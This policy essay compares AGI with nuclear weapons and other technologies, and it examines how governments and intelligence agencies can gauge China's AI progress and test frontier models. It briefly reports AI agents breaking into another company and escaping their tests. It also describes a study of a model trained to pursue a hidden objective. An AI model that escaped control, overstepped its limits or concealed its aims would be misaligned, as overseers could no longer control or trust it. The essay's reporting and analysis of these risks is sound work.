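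The next dispute is over when to strike. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps. Suppose AI does 80 percent of a laboratory's research this year, 90 percent next year and 95 percent the year after, and the remaining human work sets the pace. Research would run five, then ten, then twenty times as fast as before, and would still not be fully automated. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, also notes that a laboratory could automate AI research without aiming to, because a model that programs better will usually help with AI research too.

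Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AIs designs its successors without people, is a usable red line, that most projections give rivals months or years to react, and that vague lines can still deter. They point out that no country has taken down the US power grid, even though Washington never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a military response. But an intelligence recursion, unlike a national blackout, could start without rivals noticing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how rivals could attack a harmless cloud-computing project or miss a new algorithm that needs few chips.

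Even a well-timed attack might only delay the project. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected just 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI's essay draws on, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other and both carried on more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related argument by RAND's Iskander Rehman, with Mazarr and Mueller, that a government may as well try, because giving up a project leaves it about as badly off as losing the project to sabotage. If a project costs $200 billion and a government values winning at $10 trillion, trying is worthwhile on average unless sabotage has more than a 98 percent chance of success. Fear of a wider war could change that calculation, but MAIM would then deter through the threat of war, which would make it much more like the nuclear standoff its defenders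 distinguish it from.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it stops no one. A government that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, may avoid the riskiest methods, and learns from early, limited attacks how strongly its rivals object. This is a reasonable defense of sabotage as a way to slow rivals down, but it claims much less than the original promise that no power would dare make the attempt.

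Finally, critics fear what Rehman and his colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja say that the race to superintelligence causes this danger and that MAIM merely organizes it. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* lends them some support. In its simplest game, played once, the United States and China would both get the most economic growth by cooperating, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other regardless of what the other does, so both do. Real governments interact repeatedly, however, which gives them reasons for restraint that a one-time game lacks.

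The two camps give opposite advice about protecting data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a grave escalation. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI systems, and to pledge not to attack China's. Frelinger and Mueller also see resilience as the lesson of the Cold War. Both camps can cite history, since the superpowers protected their missiles but agreed in 1972 to leave their cities largely undefended. A data center resembles a missile because it is the source of the power that rivals fear, and a city because it is a civilian asset that they can threaten. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is favorable to deterrence, warns that if projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only threat left is a missile strike.

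Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make a good case that the United States shouldn't expect China to passively watch an American bid for dominance, but their argument that the resulting threats would be stable is much weaker.

### The Baruch Plan

On June 14, 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations for international control of atomic energy. A new authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, starting with the mines. It would inspect freely, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system worked, the United States would give up its bombs.

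The plan grew out of a study by Dean Acheson, David Lilienthal and a group of advisers that included Robert Oppenheimer. They thought that inspectors would never keep up with national programs that could claim to be peaceful. If the authority alone could run plants able to make bomb material, anyone who found a national one would know at once that something was wrong. MIRI's alternative to MAIM would similarly move the red line back from automated research to chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can see more easily.

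The Soviet Union, which was already working on its own atomic bomb, wanted existing bombs banned and destroyed first. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control, would have required it to admit inspectors while the United States still held the only bombs. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect. A country that leads in AI and proposes international control would meet the same suspicion, because any freeze would also preserve its lead.

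In one respect, AI would be harder to hand over to an international authority than nuclear technology would have been. In 1946 no one depended on nuclear electricity, so the authority would have taken little away from ordinary people. Today the same data centers train frontier models and serve hundreds of millions of customers. For such reasons, some contributors to the essays by Kreps and colleagues think traditional arms control suits AGI poorly, and one proposal is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. International control of nuclear technology later succeeded in part. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear material without owning it, and far fewer countries have the bomb than many people expected in the 1960s.

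### Compton's number

The historical record doesn't support Shanahan and Reiner's claim, in the foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, that in 1942 Arthur Compton had to "put a number on the odds" of igniting the atmosphere and then decide whether to proceed.

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled in a 1991 interview that Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists in 1942 whether an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and set off a chain reaction (Horgan, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Bethe said Oppenheimer was alarmed and told his superior, Compton. Bethe did the calculation, found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and quickly persuaded Teller and Oppenheimer. A fuller analysis by Emil Konopinski and two colleagues, written up in 1946, found that the heated air would always lose energy faster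 than the reactions could supply it. It concluded that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started" (quoted in Inside Science, *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

The number came from Compton's 1959 magazine interview with the novelist Pearl Buck. According to Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Compton said he would have stopped if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million. Horgan gives one in three million, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which calls the whole story apocryphal, gives three in 100,000. Kent found no calculation that could have produced any such probability. Bethe had written that Buck misunderstood Compton, and later told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton probably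 did say it, because he never corrected Buck.

If Compton meant it, his limit was far stricter than most people's limits for AI. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. A 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 10 million people amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, and some of the institute's respondents would accept a much larger chance than 1 percent.

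The physicists' example is still useful, but as a reason to examine mechanisms before looking for a number. Teller named a specific reaction, which his colleagues could check against physics they already understood. Konopinski's group was not completely certain. It admitted that the real process might be more complicated and recommended further work. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for an AI that might escape control.

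*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, which calls the probability of losing control of superintelligence the "Compton constant," identifies another difference between AGI and nuclear weapons, which is that each new AI system poses a new risk. Once physicists knew that one bomb couldn't ignite the air, they knew the same about the next bomb of that size. If every new AI system had a 1 percent chance of permanently escaping control, and a company released two a year, the chance of at least one escape in ten years would be about 18 percent.

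### Where the likeness holds

Neustadt and May would have begun with a list.

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Governments and their contractors | Mostly private companies |
| Uses | Destruction and deterrence; related technology also produces electricity | Nearly any mental work |
| Copying | A thief with the design still needs fissile material | A thief with the files needs only enough chips |
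| Visibility | A test leaves traces that aircraft and sensors can detect | Outsiders can see large data centers but not what the models inside can do |
| Moment of success | The first explosion, on July 16, 1945 | No agreed test |
| What inspectors can count | Kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium | Chips, although the number needed keeps falling |
| Acting on its own | No | To a growing extent |

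AGI most resembles nuclear weapons in the physical equipment it requires. Both technologies need large, expensive installations and materials that few suppliers can make, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced chips to uranium and want states to keep track of them. But better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips that a given ability requires, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb has fallen only modestly since 1945. A treaty limit on chips would therefore weaken every year, as Gladstone's proposed limits on training would have.

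A bigger difference is that an AI model is easier to copy than a bomb. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the American bomb in 1945, but Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build a reactor, and they didn't test a bomb until 1949. Someone who stole a finished AI model could have it running within days. That makes a monopoly harder to keep and gives a frightened rival an alternative to bombing. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination, partly because China could steal it. In the comments on their article, a reader who defended *Superintelligence Strategy* replied that theft could count as a kind of maiming, since it narrows the gap.

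The lack of a clear moment when AGI has been achieved matters most for deterrence and treaties. In 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles from the Soviet nuclear test on paper filters, but some senior American officials needed more evidence before they believed the test had happened. The Modern War Institute expects no comparable way to detect superintelligence and thinks people may recognize it only gradually. The United States and China could sincerely disagree for months about whether one of them had it.

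Nuclear strategy also offers little guidance on a weapon with aims of its own. A government can keep thousands of warheads for decades without using one, and they still deter attacks. Superintelligence is useful to its owner only when someone runs it, and running it creates the risk of losing control. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into another company while OpenAI was only testing them.

### Other comparisons

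If a laboratory told the government that its new model was far better than any other at finding software flaws, an official thinking of the Manhattan Project would want to take over the model and keep it secret. An official thinking of electricity would want agencies and businesses to start using it, and would worry about training and data. Hendrycks and colleagues call electricity a weak comparison. Electricity has had military value, but no country has feared that a rival would use it to disarm them within a year.

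Biological weapons resemble AI in several ways that nuclear weapons do not. Pathogens are easy to copy, private laboratories have good reasons to study them, and they can spread without anyone ordering it. In 1979, anthrax leaked from one of the Soviet Union's own military plants, in Sverdlovsk, and killed more than sixty people. An official guided by this comparison would keep a new model contained during testing, match the precautions to its abilities, and check who was asking for access. The official would also distrust a treaty without inspectors, because the Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and still secretly ran an enormous program.

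Someone who compared AGI first to cyber operations would give software companies early access to new models so they could fix flaws in their products, and would assume that foreign spies were already in the laboratory. States break into each other's networks all the time, and deterrence seems to prevent only the worst attacks. This comparison may be the best guide to the next few years, since AI models are software and thieves and saboteurs would attack them as such. It would be a poor guide if one country suddenly pulled far ahead, which has not happened in cyber operations.

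Officials can choose among these comparisons partly by asking, as Neustadt and May advised, what new facts would change their minds. If AI does a growing share of the leading laboratory's research and competitors still match each of the laboratory's new models within months, electricity and cyber operations will look like better comparisons. If the laboratory's lead grows with each release and competitors can neither copy nor steal its models, nuclear weapons will look much more relevant than they do now.

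## Whether intelligence agencies can see a rival's progress

A country needs some idea of how advanced China's AI is to race China, deter it or sign a treaty with it. In the United States, this is largely a job for the intelligence agencies. They developed ways to count Soviet missiles during the Cold War, but their methods for judging software are much newer.

Joseph Nye, who chaired the council that writes the US government's national intelligence estimates, distinguished in 1994 between secrets and mysteries. A secret is a fact that somebody knows and a spy or a sensor could obtain, such as how well a Chinese laboratory's unreleased model did on a test last week. A mystery is a question nobody can answer yet, such as whether the laboratory's next training run will produce AGI, so even a spy who copied all of the laboratory's files wouldn't find the answer.

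A capability estimate also differs from strategic warning. An agency could correctly estimate that Chinese models are eight months behind American ones and still miss that a Chinese laboratory has just found a way to close the gap by spring. Strategic warning would require analysts to notice this in time and leaders to believe them.

### Inputs, outputs and what stays hidden

Analysts would probably start with chips, because few factories can make advanced ones. They would estimate how many China produces, imports and smuggles, then look for the power lines and data centers needed to run them. Some of this work is now public. In June 2025 the intelligence company Strider and SCSP published the addresses, operational status and computing capacity of 207 Chinese AI data centers, according to The Washington Times (2025). Papers, job advertisements and conference lists help show where the best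 researchers work.

One missed transaction can spoil the count. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how Huawei used a proxy company to get about 3 million chip dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a processor, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. They were worth about a million of Nvidia's H100 chips in computing power, whereas estimates of smuggling usually ran to tens of thousands of chips. Rented chips are harder still to count, because cloud providers don't publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese companies and apparently don't tell the US government either, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*

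A rival's finished products are easier to study than they were in the Cold War. Western analysts overrated the Soviet MiG-25 fighter until 1976, when a pilot defected to Japan in one and engineers could take it apart. China's leading laboratories mostly release open-weight models, which anyone can download, so an agency can run a rival's best public model within hours. It can also read the developers' papers explaining their methods.

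Unreleased models, new algorithms and intentions are harder to observe. An algorithm may be a few pages of mathematics, with nothing for a satellite to photograph. Insiders occasionally disclose information. In 2026, a transcript leaked of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, speaking to investors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* notes that he gave specific details about the company's computing resources and Huawei's systems. Tech Buzz China's analysts still had to check his claims against supply-chain data, since a founder has reasons to exaggerate to investors.

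Some of a rival's intentions are secret, and others are not yet settled. If China's leaders have decided to concentrate the country's chips on AGI, an intelligence agency could discover that decision, but if they haven't made up their minds, no source can report what they will do. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that limited resources and Beijing's priorities have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of AI progress as well as AGI, so a large data center is poor evidence of a race to AGI.

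### Counting chips from space

An estimate from November 2026 shows how the arithmetic works. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks the resources behind AI, studied a Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, and the directory entry Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) give the steps:

1. Count the cooling units on the roofs. Their number, type and size suggest that four buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
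2. Allow for empty racks. About 76 percent of racks in the area are reportedly occupied, which leaves about 217 megawatts.
3. Remove buildings that aren't running. Colored "ghosts" around the cooling fans in satellite images show that the fans are turning. One building shows no such signs, so the total falls to 170 megawatts.
4. Work out which chips are inside. From Huawei's estimated sales, and an assumed four months from sale to use, the researchers arrived at 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones.
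5. Convert to a common unit. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, so the site has about 81,000 "H100-equivalents".

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, has about 1,112,000, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). The first figure is 7 percent of the second.

The researchers' 90 percent range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000, or 3 to 13 percent of Colossus 2. The Colossus 2 figure is more certain because SpaceX disclosed chip counts in a stock filing, but another Epoch AI page gives 1,475,000 for the same site, which would lower Horinger's share to about 5 percent. An analyst who knew only the power consumption would have overestimated Horinger's share, because Horinger uses 18 percent as much power as Colossus 2 but its chips do less than half as much work per watt.

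A training run that took a week using all of Colossus 2 would take about fourteen weeks using all of Horinger. That is a serious handicap, but an analyst can't infer from it how good the resulting model would be. Nobody has shown that any laboratory uses all of Horinger to train one model, and three companies share Colossus 2. At least two other Chinese sites may be as large as Horinger, and a Chinese company can also rent chips abroad for training or train its model on an American model's answers.

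The largest data center in the world had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Horinger is therefore roughly two years behind the largest data centers, but Chinese models are much less than two years behind the leading ones. Computing capacity may be a better guide to how many copies of a model China can run than to how capable the model is. The number of copies matters if AI agents do the work of programmers or analysts.

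Comparisons of national computing capacity also need care. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, credits the United States with about seven times China's capacity, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses a ratio of nine to one. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. These figures don't conflict much, because the last compares only two companies' new production, and China still has Nvidia chips it bought or smuggled earlier.

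### DeepSeek, January 2025

Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, its staff told senior officials that they thought the company was four to six months ahead of its competition. The officials included some from the National Security Council and the Energy Department. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI had found a way to train one that did much better at mathematics and programming.

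DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, about five months after those meetings, so OpenAI's forecast was right. Katrina Mulligan, who handles the company's relations with military and intelligence officials, said the surprise was that the first laboratory to catch up "was not a U.S. lab; it was a Chinese lab" (The Washington Times). She called it a jarring moment for OpenAI, its competitors and the government. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on January 27 as investors reacted.

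Much of the evidence had been public. In February 2024, DeepSeek's researchers had published the training method they would later use for R1. The company released its V2 model in May and V3 in December (Lambert 2026, *Open Language Models*). On November 20, it put a preview of R1, its reasoning model, online and claimed that it matched OpenAI's on some mathematics tests. An analyst who had followed the company would have had two months' notice that a Chinese laboratory was close.

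This was mostly a failure of attention. Officials had asked how long the lead would last, but apparently not who was likely to end it. It is not known whether anyone with a clearance wrote a memo about DeepSeek that autumn, and such a memo might have gone unread.

The alarm then went too far in some respects. Many people took DeepSeek's figure of less than $6 million as the cost of building a frontier model, although its researchers had said that it covered only V3's final training run and left out earlier research and experiments. The less famous Chinese models of summer 2026 were better evidence that a rival was catching up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the 2026 models can do many of the same programming tasks as the American products that companies pay for.

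A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that government testers examined R1 within a week, "only for the results to languish internally". In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan made evaluating Chinese models part of CAISI's job.

### Testing Chinese models

CAISI published its first evaluation that autumn, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on nearly all of them, and DeepSeek's were much easier to hijack, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI next tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it scored below American models, including older ones, on programming and hacking tasks.

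The most informative evaluation, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results made it look as good as models only two months old. The difference came from the choice of tests. On a public programming benchmark, DeepSeek V4 scored 74 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On one that CAISI built and kept private, the scores were 44 and 78. A developer may have trained its model on public questions or tuned it for tests of that kind, and private questions guard well against both.

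The evaluators combined many tests into one number by giving each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. A model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the two. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. The evaluators then got the eight-month figure by looking up when American models had first reached DeepSeek V4's level.

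Public opinion about Chinese models still shifts before test results are available. On July 20, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought Moonshot's new model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". Three days later, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32 percent when asked to turn known flaws in a browser's software into working attacks, compared with an average of 76 percent for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). It did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20.

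The testers had disabled the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and ran only a few tests on Kimi K3. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average but finished the attack in one of ten tries. At that rate, an attacker who could try ten times would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one should be harder to attack.

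All these evaluations compare models that companies have released. If an American laboratory waits three months to release its best model and a Chinese laboratory releases its own immediately, a measured gap of eight months is an actual gap of eleven. If the Chinese laboratory waits three months and the American one doesn't, the actual gap is five months.

### What the agencies say in public

US intelligence agencies' unclassified assessments are much vaguer than CAISI's. In the 2025 Annual Threat Assessment, they wrote that China wanted to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030 (Dawn). In the 2026 edition, released on March 18, they called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Neither phrase would help an official estimate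 how long an American lead will last.

The Pentagon's annual report on China's military, published in December 2025, went slightly further, judging that Chinese progress on language and reasoning models during 2024 had narrowed the gap with the leading American models. But that judgment covered the previous year, and at least one generation of models had appeared since. The report estimated China's nuclear stockpile to be in the low 600s of warheads, while on AI it mainly described the direction of progress. The classified versions may well contain more.

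Outside estimates of the current gap run from about three months to nine:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models on December 3.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of a little over four months in the length of task that open models could handle.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached that figure with a Chinese model, GLM-5.3.
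- Wang gives American laboratories a lead of six to nine months.

The first three compare open models with closed ones, which is nearly the same as comparing China with the United States because the best open models are Chinese. The gap tends to be larger on hacking than on general tests. It also depends on which American company is used for the comparison. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index in October. A fair summary is that the best public Chinese models are about half a year behind, give or take three months.

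The next few months may show how much of China's progress depended on the United States. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes moves in November to cut off China's access to smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models at the same time. If Chinese laboratories keep pace without these, analysts will have to raise their estimate of what China can do on its own.

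### The Soviet bomb and the missile gap

American intelligence made two famous mistakes about Soviet weapons, one an underestimate and the other an overestimate. In July 1948 the CIA's director reported that the Soviet Union might conceivably have an atomic bomb by mid-1950, but that mid-1953 was the most probable date. The Soviets tested one on August 29, 1949. CIA analysts still gave the 1953 date in a report of September 20, three weeks after the explosion.

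They had reasoned largely from inputs. They believed the Soviet Union was short of uranium and would need years to get enough, and they underestimated how much its miners could extract from poor ore. They also didn't know how much Fuchs and other spies had handed over. An analyst who looks only at Huawei's factories could make a similar mistake today by treating a shortage of domestically made chips as a firm limit and overlooking what China can buy, rent or copy.

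In the case of the missile gap, US intelligence agencies overestimated the Soviet Union. In early 1960 they projected that it would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, they cut their estimate of the existing force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The real number seems to have been about four. Soviet factories could probably have built many more missiles, but the first model was huge and slow to fuel, and Nikita Khrushchev chose to wait for a better one while boasting about the missiles he had.

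Here the analysts had estimated what the Soviets could do and assumed they would do it. People who see every Chinese data center as part of a race to AGI are making the same assumption. Physical evidence corrected both Cold War errors, radioactive dust in 1949 and photographs of launch sites in 1961, but there is no close equivalent for an unreleased model.

### Who gains from a high or low estimate

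In 1960 the Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, while the Army and Navy expected far fewer. Today, defense officials seeking money and companies seeking lighter regulation benefit if China looks close behind in AI. Analysts also have a personal reason to overestimate threats, because missing one can end a career, while exaggerations are often forgotten. *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (The National Interest, 2026) argues that this year's threat assessment underestimates America's adversaries, which is a more common complaint than that an assessment is too alarming.

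American institutions also have reasons to understate a rival's progress. American laboratories want investors and customers to believe that they lead, and the Commerce Department is meant to promote American AI as well as test its rivals. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear "that American AI dominates", in a statement released by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. CAISI's evaluators chose their DeepSeek V4 tests before seeing the results, which is good protection against this kind of pressure.

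The debate over export controls gives people reasons to overstate or understate the gap between American and Chinese AI. Supporters can cite a wide gap as proof that the controls work or a narrow one as a reason to tighten them, while opponents can cite a narrow gap as proof that they are useless. Chinese companies also have mixed motives. They want their models to look good, but a company that uses smuggled chips will want to hide how many it has.

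### What would give usable warning

Some kinds of evidence give much earlier notice of a rival's progress than others. The first lead time in this table comes from measurements by Epoch AI, and the others are rough guesses.

| Sign | How an agency might see it | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| A new data center building | Satellite images | About two years |
| Several companies' chips moving to one project | Informants, shipping records, intercepted messages | Months |
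| Leading researchers stop publishing or traveling | Journals, conference lists | Months, but ambiguous |
| A laboratory uses much more computing than its customers need | Power use compared with public sales and traffic | Weeks or months |
| A new public model beats American ones on private tests | Downloading and testing it | None |

The second sign may matter most. If China has a ninth of America's computing power but puts it all into one project, while five American companies split theirs equally, the Chinese project has more than half as much as each of them. Parrack treats such pooling as one of the main objections to letting the United States slow down. Pooling would also take orders, contracts and many people, all of which spies know how to look for.

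A halt in published research can also be a sign of secret military work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. But companies also stop publishing to protect trade secrets, as OpenAI did, so a halt doesn't necessarily indicate military work.

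Because a secret sprint to AGI is probably uncommon, many of the alarms raised by even good indicators will be false. Suppose that the chance of a sprint in a given year is 5 percent, and that a set of signs would appear in 80 percent of real sprints and 10 percent of ordinary years. When the signs appear, the chance that a sprint is underway is only about 30 percent. That is high enough to justify sending more spies and testing every new Chinese model, but far too low to justify sabotaging a data center.

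Warnings of progress that comes from new algorithms will probably arrive late whatever the agencies do. Testers had results for R1 within a week, and an agency that expects late warnings can at least decide in advance who will read such results and who has to respond.

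## Whether governments can judge AI for themselves

Government testers could examine DeepSeek's R1 within a week because anyone could download it. The best American models are closed, meaning each company runs its own models, sells access and decides what else to disclose. An official who wants to know what an unreleased model can do usually has to ask the company that built it. The company may be honestly mistaken, or it may pick the tests that make its product look good. Agencies need their own people and tools to notice either problem.

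### What checking a company's claims involves

Some claims are easy to check. Anyone with an account can test whether a chatbot refuses to help plan an attack, as the Government Accountability Office's investigators did this spring. Checking a company's test scores takes more work, but the results can differ greatly from what the company reported. CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro much further behind than DeepSeek's own results had suggested.

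Hidden tendencies are much harder to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's training data and weights (the numbers that make up the model) found the aim. The fourth could only send the model questions, as a customer would, and did not find it. Four teams are a tiny sample, but the result suggests that testers' access may matter as much as their skill.

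Government offices often get no more than a customer's access. An Air Force office complained to auditors that it had too little information about the data, algorithms or characteristics of contractors' proprietary models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the audit. After AI models broke out of their tests this summer, leaders of a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. That was a sensible first step, but a briefing gives Congress the company's account of what happened. In September, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues were still asking what instructions the models had received, and noted that the published reports on the incidents varied in rigor.

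The national security professionals who took the Institute for Security and Technology's survey didn't think their institutions were ready. When asked whether operators could detect an AI agent that had exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behavior, 48 percent said it depended entirely on implementation, and 26 percent thought it difficult or impossible. At most about a quarter were more confident. They also said that no institution had a mechanism for acting on a warning sign of lost control, so even a good tester might have nobody to report to. They thought the workforce's poor understanding of AI, bad data and slow purchasing held back military use of AI more than the technology itself did. Most respondents work on AI, and specialists tend to think the government needs more specialists, but auditors have found much the same thing.

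### The October 2026 audit of the Pentagon

On October 14, 2026, GAO published an audit of "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its efforts to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. A Senate committee had asked for it. Over two years the auditors questioned officials at the Pentagon's central AI office and surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Defense Intelligence Agency and Cyber Command. Each of the ten answered for one AI system or use. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* gives the main results:

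- Nine had set up a body to oversee AI, or had started to.
- Six had identified operational risks in their chosen case, and four had not.
- Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's output once it was in use, and three didn't know.
- Four said that none of the requirements for their case matched the department's Responsible AI principles.

The auditors warned that ten cases can't represent the whole department. The offices were also describing their own checking, and they did so between June and August 2025, before GenAI.mil and before Hegseth told the Pentagon to move faster in his January strategy.

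A 2023 memo authorized ten positions, including an AI ethicist, for the division that runs the program. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that only three were filled as of February 2026. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The council through which different parts of the department share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because its organizers were busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. During those months, officials in four parts of the department had difficulties that they thought colleagues could have helped with. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in a 2022 plan were unfinished.

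Officials also told the auditors that the department had reported 378 uses of AI, and that the true number was probably higher. The central office's three employees mostly write guidance, which the armed services and agencies are supposed to apply with their own staff, so dividing 378 by three would overstate how many systems each employee has to watch. The count is also a poor measure of the work involved, since one entry could be a program that sorts photographs and another a chatbot with a million users.

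The division's instructions are a bigger worry than its size. Officials said its job was to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, and to remove policy barriers. In August 2025 the department moved the whole AI office, which had reported to the deputy secretary, under Emil Michael, who thinks the Pentagon has deployed too little AI. Testers whose boss wants faster deployment can still do honest work, but they have a reason to avoid finding problems.

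GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter, with defined roles and a meeting schedule, and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations. In December 2023, GAO had found that the department couldn't fully identify its AI workforce or which jobs required AI skills, and its earlier workforce recommendations were still open in May 2026. Given that history, the Pentagon's agreement is weak evidence that anything will change. Even if the department complied fully, a ten-person division and a council that meets regularly would help offices share what they know but wouldn't let them look inside a contractor's model.

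### Money, pay and clearances

CAISI is the closest thing the United States has to a public laboratory for testing frontier models. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). If each employee costs $250,000 including benefits and overhead, that budget would pay for forty people and leave nothing for computing power.

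The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of NIST, the center's parent agency, has been filling in. CAISI and its British counterpart published their assessment of Kimi K3 in late July, but by August members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped releasing its reports.

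Low pay makes recruiting harder across the government. The regular federal pay scale tops out at just under $200,000, while leading AI companies advertise research jobs at more than $300,000 before stock. Agencies can pay some specialists above that scale, and some people will take a large pay cut for work they think matters. Britain's institute has hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who must have come for reasons other than salary. But people are less likely to take a pay cut to join an office that loses two directors in four months.

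In recent years a top-secret clearance has typically taken about eight months, so someone hired in January might not start classified work until September. By then several companies would have replaced the models the new employee knew best.

There is less public information about the other agencies. Intelligence agencies classify most of their staffing figures, so outsiders can't tell how many employees could evaluate a frontier model. The State Department dismissed more than 1,300 people in July 2025, but that total doesn't show how many of them understood AI or whether anyone replaced them. Diplomats would need people who understand AI to negotiate an agreement on it, because they would have to know which terms anyone could verify.

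### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Talks over its terms broke down in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

The government argued that laws and elected officials should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that its supplier shouldn't have a veto. A commander can't plan an operation around software whose maker might object halfway through. Pentagon officials also said they had no interest in illegal surveillance, so they saw the exceptions as a matter of principle about who decides.

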